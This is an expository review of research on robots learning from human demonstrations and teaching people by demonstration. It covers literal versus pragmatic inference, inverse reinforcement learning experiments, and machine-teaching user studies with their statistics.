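### Informative demonstrations and clean ones

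Many robots now learn by imitation from camera images, and for them a good demonstration may simply be one that is easy to copy. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. Their learner was a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. They scripted sets of 30 successful demonstrations for two simulated tasks. In one set, the path, gripper angle and timing were all consistent, and in each of the others, one of these varied.

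| What varied between demonstrations | Robot's success at grasping | Robot's success at inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Angle of the gripper | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0% |

The consistent demonstrations helped the robot only because they gave its network one movement to copy instead of many. They added no information about the goal, which didn't need to be inferred because each policy learned a single task. Varied paths might be more useful for learning a reward, since success by several routes suggests that the route doesn't matter.

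Features that help a human watcher, such as the pauses adults make for infants, can even harm an algorithm that learns by imitation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four robot policies on one pick-and-place task, including two pretrained robot foundation models. Two of the four often failed to start moving. Cutting an idle period from the beginning of the demonstrations fixed this in one of them, presumably because it had learned to copy the idling.

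A demonstration also has to suit the robot's body. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), people demonstrated how to insert a peg, some of them with feedback on whether the robot could perform their movements. A standard algorithm trained on demonstrations without feedback never succeeded. The paper's own algorithm, trained on demonstrations given with both visual and touch feedback, succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but the two cases differ in algorithm as well as demonstrations.

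These results make it harder to interpret any experiment in which an imitation learner does better after people are asked to teach. The teachers may have conveyed the goal more clearly, or they may just have moved more tidily. Tidier movement can't explain the maximum-likelihood IRL result, because people showing the tile game took longer and more wandering paths than people doing it. It could explain part of the two-ball result, where the pedagogical teacher was more consistent and less ambiguous.

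No published study of robot foundation models or language models seems to compare demonstrations chosen to teach a goal with plain ones. A demonstration for a language model is usually an answer written by an expert. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the simplest way to use such answers is behavioural cloning, and that newer methods infer a reward model from them. Both approaches use answers that are meant to be good but haven't been selected for what they rule out. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) makes the language model the teacher. The model is shown the path that a learner took through a network of rewards and chooses one connection to reveal, so the study tests how the model teaches, not how it learns.

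## Whether a learner should assume it is being taught

A robot's designer seldom knows whether its users will teach it or just do the task. The robot may therefore take a teacher's actions literally, as if the teacher were just doing the task, or it may assume that someone is teaching when they aren't. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake never turns out better than the first, and they suggest that a literal robot may be the safer choice.

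### What each mistake costs

Their example of the pavement and the grass shows how the downsides of literal and pragmatic interpretation differ. After seeing someone walk on the pavement, the literal robot still thinks there is a one in three chance that walking on the grass is allowed, while the pragmatic robot thinks there is none. If they see someone walk on the grass, both robots conclude that it is allowed.

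We can score a robot by squaring the difference between its probability that the grass is allowed and the truth (1 or 0), then averaging over all cases. If the grass is forbidden, a literal robot watching someone who is just walking has a squared error of $(1/3)^2 = 1/9$. If it is allowed, the person takes the pavement half the time, with an error of $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$, and the grass half the time, with no error, for an average of 2/9. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 1/6.

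| Person | Robot | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.056 |
| Just walking | Literal | 0.167 |
| Just walking | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

The pragmatic robot does worst with an ordinary walker because it is sometimes certain of something false. But the two robots differ only in confidence. If they only had to name the more likely answer, both would answer "forbidden" after the pavement and "allowed" after the grass, and both would be right every time with a teacher and three quarters of the time with an ordinary walker.

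### A proof in three lines

The same order holds in any *common-payoff game*, where both players receive the same payoff, as in an assistance game. Let $H_0$ be the literal human, $H_1$ the teaching human, $R_0$ the literal robot and $R_1$ the pragmatic robot. Let $U(H, R)$ be the pair's payoff, which can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's inference.

The proof needs two premises. Each robot must be a *best response* to the human it expects, so that no other robot would do better with that human. The teaching human only has to be an improvement, doing at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. People can therefore be far from ideal teachers. The ranking follows:

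$$
\begin{aligned}
U(H_1, R_1) &\ge U(H_1, R_0) && \text{because } R_1 \text{ is the best response to } H_1\\
&\ge U(H_0, R_0) && \text{because } H_1 \text{ improves on } H_0 \text{ for } R_0\\
&\ge U(H_0, R_1) && \text{because } R_0 \text{ is the best response to } H_0
\end{aligned}
$$

A person can try to teach and still violate the second premise. The teacher described earlier, for example, repeatedly crosses a safe orange tile, which suggests that the tile is valuable.

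The theorem also assumes that the teacher is planning for a robot that takes demonstrations literally. People who expect a pragmatic partner may leave more unsaid. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) examined this with artificial speakers and learners in a small language game. Explicit, literal language helped learners at every level of pragmatic ability, but learners needed pragmatic reasoning to learn from speakers who used it. Pragmatic speakers save effort by relying on the listener to infer what they leave out. The cook in ChefWorld who waits for a turn relies on the robot in the same way.

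### Choosing a robot without knowing the person

The theorem ranks human-robot pairs, but a designer chooses only the robot. A designer who cares most about the worst case has reason to choose the literal robot, because its worst result, $U(H_0, R_0)$, is at least as high as the pragmatic robot's worst result, $U(H_0, R_1)$.

If the designer cares about average error, the answer depends on the proportion $p$ of people who teach. In the grass example, the literal robot's average error is $p/18 + (1-p)/6$ and the pragmatic robot's is $(1-p)/4$. The pragmatic robot is better when more than 60 per cent of people teach.

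In other games the threshold could be much lower. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order of the proof, are 100, 60, 50 and 45. These numbers satisfy the theorem, but a pragmatic robot gains 40 points with a teacher and loses only 5 with anyone else, so it is the better choice if more than one person in nine teaches. The theorem isn't enough to choose a robot without evidence about how people behave and how much each mistake lowers the payoff.

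### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan looked for that evidence in the recordings from the 2016 coloured-tile experiment. They used the models of doing and showing from Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper, with the settings that had best matched the same recordings. Each robot began by considering all eight reward functions equally likely, watched a demonstration and named the one it then found most probable. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

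1. the literal robot watching people who were showing the task
2. the pragmatic robot watching people who were showing it
3. the literal robot watching people who were only doing it
4. the pragmatic robot watching people who were only doing it

According to the theorem, the second pair should have ranked first. The difference between those two pairs was not statistically significant, so the data don't prove that a literal robot learns more from teachers. But they show no benefit from assuming that people are teaching, even when people were trying to teach and the researchers had tuned the model to those people's demonstrations.

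The last pair did significantly worse than the first, as the theorem predicts. But the two pairs had different people as well as different robots, and the showing group's demonstrations were more informative to begin with. Comparing the two robots on the same demonstrations is a fairer test of the assumption.

When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as expected. Real teachers must therefore differ from the simulated ones in a way that hurts the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. The pragmatic robot was a best response to the model of a teacher, not to actual people, so the first line of the proof no longer applied.

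They first suspected that some people in the showing group weren't teaching. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the doing group, but the showing model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the showing group. In a simulation where teachers followed the showing model 70 per cent of the time and the doing model otherwise, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

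They also tried mixing the two models within each person. At every step, the simulated person follows the showing model with probability $\alpha$ and the doing model with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$H_M(a \mid s, r) = \alpha\, H_P(a \mid s, r) + (1-\alpha)\, H_L(a \mid s, r)$$

The best single value for the showing group was 0.5. Even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because people sometimes take actions that are almost impossible under one model. If an action has a one in a million chance under the showing model and a 30 per cent chance under the doing model, a mixture with only 1 per cent of the doing model raises the chance to about 3 in 1,000.

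The pragmatic robot was still right 97 per cent of the time with $\alpha = 0.5$ for everyone, and 90 per cent with a separate value for each person. The individual values tended to cluster towards two extremes, so an average value describes individual teachers poorly.

Variation between people is part of the explanation, but Milli and Dragan acknowledge that it isn't enough, because a fall of about ten percentage points would still leave the pragmatic robot ahead of the literal one. People must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and the literal robot seems to perform better under those departures too. This is a stronger argument for the literal robot than the theorem, although it rests on one game and one group of online workers. But human observers in the same game gained slightly from knowing that a player meant to communicate, so people may interpret lessons in a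 way the robot's model misses.

### Why a better model of people can mislead a robot

Milli and Dragan report that the pragmatic robot inferred the reward function no more accurately when it used the mixture model, even though that model predicted people's actions much better than the pure showing model did. Their results apply the same $\alpha$ to everyone, so a robot that estimates how much each person is teaching might still do better.

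Predicting what someone will do, given their goal, is a different problem from inferring their goal from what they do. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, retold here with cooks. Three cooks want salad, and their first ingredients are spinach, spinach and tomatoes. Six want soup, and two start with tomatoes and four with bread. Two models agree that a salad cook starts with spinach two thirds of the time and tomatoes one third. They disagree about soup:

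| | Soup cook starts with tomatoes | Soup cook starts with bread | Belief in soup after seeing tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model 1 matches the cooks exactly and gives their choices a probability four times as high as Model 2 does. But two of the three cooks who started with tomatoes wanted soup, so Model 2 is the better guide to their goals. It gives the nine correct goals a joint probability of $(1/3)(2/3)^2 \approx 0.148$, compared with $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$ for Model 1. (The paper prints $(2/3)^3$ in place of $(2/3)^2$, which would reverse the result, but the claim is true with the correct figure.)

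Model 2 does better here by luck. The robot assumes that soup and salad are equally popular, but twice as many cooks want soup as salad, and Model 2's own error happens to offset this mistake. If the robot assumed the correct proportions, it would do better with Model 1. Offsetting errors of this kind can't explain the result in the tile game, where each reward function came up equally often and the robot correctly assumed that it would.

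A more general reason comes from rearranging Bayes' rule. For a model $m$, an action $x$ and a goal $\theta$,

$$\log m(x \mid \theta) = \log m(\theta \mid x) + \log m(x) - \log p(\theta)$$

The left-hand side measures how well the model predicts the action. The first term on the right measures how well it infers the goal. The second measures how well it predicts the action without knowing the goal, and the last is the same for every model. A model can therefore improve its predictions entirely through the second term. In the tile game, it might correctly expect teachers to wander back and forth under every reward function but still misjudge which colours they would visit under each. Milli and Dragan mention training a model directly on how well it infers goals, but this is harder to compute.

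### A literal robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that literal robots also have a serious weakness. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place, either at the side or on top. The human goes first. A wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

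An expert working alone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape may start with either position. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is $b$ and the human places a block at the side, a literal robot's belief rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

The grass example has the same structure, and $b = 1/2$ gives the same two thirds. The formula already assumes the human makes no mistakes, so expecting the human to be more careful can't raise the belief further. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*.

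The robot will help build the wide shape only if its belief is above one half, which requires $b$ to be above one third. Suppose $b = 0.2$ and the human wants the wide shape. If they place their block at the side, the robot's belief rises to only one third, so it puts its own block on top. If they place it on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Both choices produce the tall shape.

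One action cannot make the robot certain of the true goal if the best action for that goal would also suit another. If the robot starts with probability $b$ on the true goal, an expert has $k$ equally good actions for that goal and $m$ for its only rival, and the $k$ actions are among the $m$, then one action can raise the robot's confidence to at most $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. The human in this game has only one block to place. With more blocks, and $m = 2k$ for each, every action would double the odds of the true goal, so three actions would raise the robot's confidence from 20 per cent to 67 per cent.

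### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling with a robot that works through four imagined players in turn:

1. An expert does the task alone.
2. A literal robot interprets every action as the expert's and usually, though not always, gives the best response.
3. A teaching human chooses actions by predicting how the literal robot will respond.
4. A pragmatic robot, the one that actually acts, interprets every action as the teaching human's.

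With $b = 0.2$ and a temperature of 1 for the literal robot, that robot would place its block at the side 34 per cent of the time after the human did so, and on top 12 per cent of the time after the human chose the top. The teaching human can then expect these scores:

| Human places a block | Score if they want the wide shape | Score if they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | **0.68** | 1.32 |
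| On top | −0.24 | **1.76** |

An expert working alone who wanted the tall shape wouldn't care whether the side or the top block came first. The human teacher places the first block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. A pragmatic robot that expects the teacher to make no mistakes is therefore certain of the goal after one block, whatever it believed before.

The signal depends on the imagined literal robot being slightly unreliable. If it always gave its best response, both positions would lead to the tall shape and the human would have no reason to prefer either. As the literal robot becomes more reliable, the difference between the scores shrinks, so only a very careful human would act on it.

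A block at the side is also a weaker signal when the robot starts out more confident in the wrong goal, so the human must be more careful. With the literal robot's temperature still at 1, a pragmatic robot that starts at $b = 0.2$ needs to expect a human with a $\beta$ (one divided by the temperature) of about 2.8 before the block takes its belief above one half. If it starts at $b = 0.01$, it needs to expect a $\beta$ of about 270. The temperature that fitted the showing group in the tile game corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 4.5, although the two games award points on different scales.

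### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if the game meets two conditions. First, the teaching human's best actions for one goal must never be best for another. Second, the pair must be able to score as much when the human has to signal the goal as they would if the robot had known it from the start. They call such games *action-separable*.

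A human and a robot can't earn a higher payoff than they would if the robot already knew the goal. If the human's first action reveals the goal without reducing the payoff, they reach that maximum. Because they share the payoff, neither could then gain by changing strategy alone.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the two conditions. It calculates the literal robot's belief and likely response after every possible human action, then uses these to find the teaching human's best actions for each goal. If two goals share a best action, or if a signal would lose points, it reports that the method doesn't apply. Otherwise it returns a table of goals and signals, in which the robot looks up the human's action.

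The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. With 10 goals and two players who have 5 actions each, there are 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 combinations.

The conditions exclude many of the games described earlier. Each goal needs its own signal, so there can't be more goals than human actions. That rules out the game with 10 goals and 5 actions, and the Minecraft assistant with its enormous range of buildings. The paperclip game is also excluded, because the human gives up 0.04 points to signal by making one of each item. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave it to later work to study actions that narrow down the goals without identifying one.

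The only test of the method was a calculation of beliefs in the block game, with two goals and no human participants. The game is also an easy test of inference, because the pragmatic robot's best move after either signal is to place its block at the side. A robot that always did this without watching the human would score just as well.

### Where the two arguments conflict

The block game also agrees with Milli and Dragan's theorem. The table shows the average score when $b = 0.2$ and one person in five wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot assumes a perfect teacher.

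| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Only doing the task | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |

People who want the wide shape never get it from the literal robot but always get it from the pragmatic one, even if they aren't trying to teach, because they have to place a block at the side anyway. Only people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching do worse with the pragmatic robot. Half of them start at the side, and the robot takes this as a request for the wide shape.

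Milli and Dragan's theorem and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument both hold in this game. The theorem concerns the payoff a pair receives, and by that measure the pragmatic robot with an ordinary user is the worst of the four pairs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether the human has any action that will get them what they want. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

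Which robot a designer should choose depends on $b$ and on how many users teach. With $b = 0.2$, the pragmatic robot has the higher average if more than half of users teach. With $b = 0.01$, about 98 per cent would have to teach for it to have the higher average. When $b$ is above one third, the two robots act identically.

Repeated use might favour the pragmatic robot, because someone who wants the tall shape and gets the wrong one can learn to start on top. With a literal robot, someone who wants the wide shape has nothing to learn that would help. Neither paper tests this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also don't explain why the pragmatic robot failed to benefit from real teachers in the tile game, and that result remains the best evidence for the literal robot.

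### Learners that are unsure whether they are being taught

A robot can allow for both possibilities instead of assuming one. In the grass example, suppose that 60 per cent of people teach. The literal and pragmatic robots then have the same average error, 0.1. A robot that knows the proportion would, after seeing someone on the pavement, put the chance that the grass is allowed at one in six, and its average error would be 0.083.

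People seem to adjust their interpretations in a similar way. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports experiments in which people could work out what a speaker meant by assuming the speaker was being informative. They did so when the speaker deliberately looked at the objects, but not when the speaker's movements were clearly unintentional.

In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), designers placed identical-looking keys on trays so that a user could guess which door each one opened, and users knew that someone had arranged the room to help them. The designers' placements had a correlation of 0.95 with a model of a designer who considers the user's guesses, but only 0.32 with a model that only minimised walking. The users' guesses distinguished less clearly between models. A pragmatic model had a correlation of 0.95 with them, but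 a literal model that considered only distance already reached 0.91. Users also saw only the most common arrangement for each room, which removed the variation between teachers that caused problems for Milli and Dragan's robot.

In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built a learner that estimates whether its teacher is planning. The learner repeatedly picks an option and asks whether it is good, as a recommendation system might ask about a film. A naive teacher reports whether the option paid off that time. A planning teacher considers what the learner will ask next, and may approve of a poor option because doing so will lead the learner to a better one nearby.

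Knowing that the teacher plans can save a learner many questions. With two unrelated options, a naive teacher's answers depend partly on luck, so the learner has to try both several times. A perfect planning teacher always approves of the better option and rejects the worse one, so a learner who knows this needs only one answer. For a learner who doesn't know whether the teacher plans, Peltola and colleagues use a mixture of the two teacher models, much like Milli and Dragan's. The learner starts by treating all mixing weights as equally likely, then updates its beliefs about the weight and the options together. In simulations and a user study, learning improved when the teacher planned and when the learner had a model of the teacher.

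A cruder approach is for the learner to look for choices that someone who wasn't teaching would be unlikely to make. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a tutor draws from a set of coloured balls that are mostly purple. If five demonstrations in a row are less probable than average for random draws, the learner decides that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and that purple balls don't matter for the goal. This rule will eventually mistake an ordinary tutor for one who is teaching on purpose. If half of an ordinary tutor's demonstrations fall below the average, the first run of five will take 62 demonstrations on average.

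Even a learner who is certain it is being taught may misjudge what the lesson is for. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an expert helping a beginner gather mushrooms. If the expert is thinking only of the patch in front of them, the best advice is to name a mushroom to pick. If the beginner will later forage alone, a general fact about green mushrooms may be more useful, even if there are none in this patch. The researchers call the number of choices the expert has in mind the *horizon*.

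*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) shows that a pragmatic listener who assumes a longer horizon than the speaker intended generalises too far and does worse than a literal listener. A listener who is uncertain about the horizon and infers it together with the rewards draws more cautious conclusions but avoids this mistake. Such uncertainty protects a learner only against the possibilities its designer included. It gave Milli and Dragan's robot no benefit in the tile game, where people departed from both of the models in its mixture.

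## Machines that teach people by demonstration

A robot can also be the teacher. It already has its reward function, and the people around it need to predict what it will do. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another car because its reward function puts safety far above speed. The braking may frighten a passenger who doesn't know this and so doesn't expect it.

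Passengers can learn how a self-driving car behaves by riding in it, but they learn little from most driving. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. Huang and colleagues wanted to pick a few revealing situations and show people how the car handles them. The car always drives as well as it can, so only the choice of situations is tailored to teaching, as in SCOT. But SCOT was designed for a learner whose algorithm is known, whereas nobody knows exactly how people learn from a demonstration.

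### Choosing driving examples for people

The researchers simulated a car on a three-lane motorway with one other car, in 21,216 situations. The car's reward function weighed its distance from the other car against acceleration, changes of speed, turning and progress towards its goal. An algorithm picked up to ten examples, each time adding the one that would most increase a viewer's belief in the true weights.

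Its choice depends on how the viewer decides whether weights $\theta$ could explain the route they see. An exact viewer rejects $\theta$ unless the route is optimal under it. One example was enough to teach such a viewer, because every other candidate would have produced at least a slightly different route in that situation.

People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modeled approximate viewers. These compare the observed route $\xi$ with the best route under $\theta$, written $\xi_\theta$, using some measure of distance $d$. One type rejects $\theta$ only if the distance is above a threshold. The other never rejects it completely:

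$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi,\, \xi_\theta)}$$

Suppose two candidates give routes that are, on average, 20 centimetres and 3 metres from the observed route. An exact viewer rejects both, and a viewer with a threshold of half a metre rejects only the second. With $\lambda = 1$ per metre, the formula multiplies the belief in the first by 0.82 and the belief in the second by 0.05 before rescaling.

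The distance can be physical, as here, or it can be the reward that the observed route would lose under $\theta$. It can also depend only on strategy, so that two routes count as the same if both merge in front of the other car. With lost reward as the distance, the formula is a standard model of noisy experts, similar to the Boltzmann policy but applied to whole routes.

The researchers tested the resulting lessons on 191 people and kept the data from the 161 who passed an attention check. After seeing the examples, people chose which of four routes best matched the car's style in each of six new situations. Their score was their confidence, from 1 to 7, counted as negative if they were wrong.

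The model that uses physical distance and a threshold produced the best lessons, which taught people significantly better than the exact model's single example (p = .025). But the researchers picked this model for the comparison because it had done best of five, so the result is weaker than it looks. Most of the others did little better than the exact model. Models based on lost reward did worst, although the differences between distance measures were only marginally significant (p = .07).

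Another 33 people watched eight situations chosen at random, and those who watched the best model's lesson did not do significantly better than them (p = .23). This seems to be because people expected the car to repeat whatever they had seen it do. People who had seen it merge in front of another car but never behind one were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither.

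Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until the lesson covered the car's different strategies, and tested this on 63 more people. Examples chosen by the best model now taught people better than random examples (p = .049), but random examples with the same coverage did not do significantly better (p = .159). The first result might not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

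### The most informative demonstrations

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested SCOT's lessons on people using three grid tasks. In one, an agent delivers a package and loses 1 point per step and 3 for entering mud. In another, it chooses between two goals, and in the third, it can pick up a skateboard that reduces the points lost per step. The researchers drew the objects as plain shapes so that nobody could guess that mud was bad. They told people which features affected the score, but not by how much. After watching the demonstrations, people were asked to find the best route in six new grids for each task.

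In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task, with low, medium or maximum information about the reward function. SCOT chose the maximum-information demonstrations, which should have taught people the most if they learned as SCOT assumes. But they got 61 per cent of the new routes right after maximum information, 65 per cent after medium and 67 per cent after low. Each group had only 18 people, so these differences don't show that informative demonstrations are worse, but the expected advantage did not appear. People also tended to rate demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained (p = .04).

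SCOT's demonstrations involve close decisions, and one route may reveal several facts about the reward function. Lee and colleagues thought that people might struggle to take in so much at once. In a second experiment, they showed 108 people five demonstrations per task and tried *scaffolding*, a teaching method that starts with easier material and builds up.

People did equally well whether the demonstrations went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. A third group saw only highly informative demonstrations and got 46 per cent of the hardest tests right, compared with 34 per cent for the easy-to-hard group (p = .05). Informative demonstrations were therefore not too hard to learn from when people saw five of them, although this group did slightly worse on easier tests.

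How the demonstrations looked mattered more than their order. Some lessons left out irrelevant mud and varied as little as possible from one demonstration to the next, so that people could see what had changed the agent's route. People who saw these lessons got 45 per cent of the hardest tests right, compared with 31 per cent for people whose demonstrations were cluttered and dissimilar.

### Showing people what they don't expect

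SCOT may also misjudge which demonstrations are informative. It calculates what a route reveals by comparing it with alternatives that differ by one action and are optimal from then on. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) argues that people compare the route they see with the whole route they expected.

Suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud. Someone watching learns that mud is bad, but not how bad. On the next map, going round the mud takes four extra steps, and this person may expect the robot to go round it again. The robot goes straight through, because for it mud is only as bad as three extra steps. The person learns from this surprise that mud is no worse than four extra steps.

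The algorithm chooses each demonstration as follows:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions that the person might currently believe in.
2. For every possible demonstration, work out which route each of these reward functions would lead the person to expect.
3. Turn each difference between the expected and actual routes into a half-space of possible reward weights.
4. Choose the demonstration that shrinks the range of possible beliefs by the largest factor, then update the range and repeat.

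If the person in the example thinks the penalty for crossing mud is between 2 and 10 steps, the robot's direct route narrows that range by a factor of four, from a width of 8 steps to 2.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 216 people and kept the data from 212. They used the delivery task, the skateboard task, and one with two kinds of tile. Half the people saw demonstrations chosen by the new method, and the other half saw ones chosen by the old method. Within each half, some lessons introduced the features gradually, for instance by covering mud before recharging stations.

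| How the algorithm chose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action alternatives | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action alternatives | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| The person's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| The person's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Choosing demonstrations by expectations raised average scores on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent (p = .048) but lowered them on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent (p = .002). It made no significant difference overall, and people found these lessons more mentally demanding.

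The table shows that the whole loss on easy tests came from people who met all the features at once. Surprising demonstrations may therefore do no harm if each one concerns only a few features. But the researchers had also weakened this group's demonstrations in two of the tasks so that every group would see the same number, and the weaker demonstrations may have contributed to the loss.

### Keeping track of what a person believes

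The 2022 algorithm assumes that people learn everything a demonstration could teach them. If someone learns less than that, the algorithm chooses later demonstrations to suit beliefs the person doesn't have. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) addresses this by testing people during the lesson and using their answers to update an estimate of what they believe.

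Half-spaces alone can't do this. If a demonstration shows that mud costs at least two steps and the person's next answer implies that they think it costs less, no reward function fits both. The researchers instead use a *particle filter*, which represents uncertainty with a cloud of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is one reward function that the person might have in mind, with a share of the total probability. The filter works like this:

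1. Scatter particles over the possible reward functions, assuming only that the person expects each step to cost something.
2. After a demonstration, compare it with the routes that the person might have expected and turn the differences into half-spaces. After a wrong answer, add a half-space containing the reward functions under which that answer would beat the correct one.
3. Reduce the share of every particle that lies outside a half-space.
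4. If the new evidence contradicts almost all the particles, add fresh ones that fit it.
5. Rescale the shares so that they add up to one. If a few particles hold nearly all the probability, replace the cloud with slightly altered copies of the likeliest ones.
6. Before choosing another demonstration or test, draw a varied sample of particles and work out what a person with each of those beliefs would expect.

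In the third step, a particle $x$ is a list of reward weights scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is a direction of length 1 pointing straight into the half-space. Apart from a constant, the filter multiplies the particle's share by

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu^\top x \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, \mu^\top x} & \text{if } \mu^\top x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how strongly the filter weights each piece of evidence. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, reports using $\kappa = 2$ and drawing 25 beliefs in the final step. With this $\kappa$, a particle 30 degrees outside the half-space keeps 37 per cent of its weight relative to one inside, and 5 per cent after three such demonstrations. The modeled person therefore learns more when the robot repeats a point, unlike SCOT's learner.

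The fifth step uses the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For 100 particles with equal shares, it is 100. If one particle holds 90 per cent of the probability, it falls to about 1.2, and the particles no longer represent a range of beliefs.

### Testing people during the lesson

A lesson in this system covers a few related facts, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for crossing mud. The robot demonstrates them and then asks the person to predict its route on a new map. If the person is wrong, the robot shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake and tests them again. If that answer is also wrong, the robot keeps correcting and testing them until they get one right.

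Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed data from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, another also had tests with corrections, and the third had the full system. All the groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the harder skateboard task. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new situations per task. The researchers measured regret, meaning how much less reward the predicted route would earn than the best one.

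Average regret was 0.42 after demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full system. The full system reduced regret by 43 per cent compared with demonstrations alone (p = .027). Most of the reduction came in the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

The group that had tests and corrections without the extra demonstrations did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, but its average was closer to the full-system group's than to the third group's. Ordinary feedback may therefore explain much of the improvement. The study did not test the full system with a simpler way of choosing the extra demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the particle filter itself contributed.

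Lee's thesis reports no significant effect when answers were scored as right or wrong, so the full system may have made people's mistakes smaller without making them much rarer. The researchers also ran the full-system group first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests the other groups should get, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot.

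### Learning from a robot's mistakes

Narayan used the same tasks but changed the tests. Some people saw the robot take a wrong route and had to explain and correct the error, instead of predicting a route from scratch. The wrong routes came from the most common mistakes in the 2024 study's data.

In one delivery test, for example, many people sent the robot through mud when it should have gone around. That route makes sense only if the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps. Seeing that the detour is better rules out that belief, so a corrected error limits which reward functions are possible, as a demonstration does. But the correction also contrasts the right route with one based on a misreading that people are known to make.

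The experiment had 39 participants. Twelve corrected errors, 13 predicted routes and explained their reasoning, and 14 only predicted routes. All received corrections when they were wrong. They took a final test immediately afterward, and 30 returned for another 24 to 36 hours later. The experiment included the delayed test because classroom studies have found that the benefits of correcting errors often appear only after a delay.

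The results supported none of Narayan's hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on either test. On average, people who had corrected errors or explained their reasoning got more answers right on the second test than on the first, while the others got fewer right. But this difference could easily have been chance (p = .59), especially with only 8 to 12 people left in each group. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

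### A robot that shows its teacher what it knows

A robot that is learning from people may also need to teach them what it has learned so far. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) gives the example of a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it about cutlery on Monday, and another teaches it about mugs on Thursday. The first person then wastes time teaching it about mugs, not knowing that it has already learned about them.

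Their robot can correct this with an *understanding statement*, in which it shows two table settings and marks the one it believes is better. A simple version of the method summarises the robot's average belief. A more complex version also keeps an estimate of what the teacher thinks the robot knows. It picks, from the statements that fit the robot's own belief, the one that would rule out most of the teacher's outdated ideas.

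In the experiment, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. They took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the truth with the elaborate statements than with none (by 0.30 standard deviations, p = .006) or with simple ones (0.24, p = .018).

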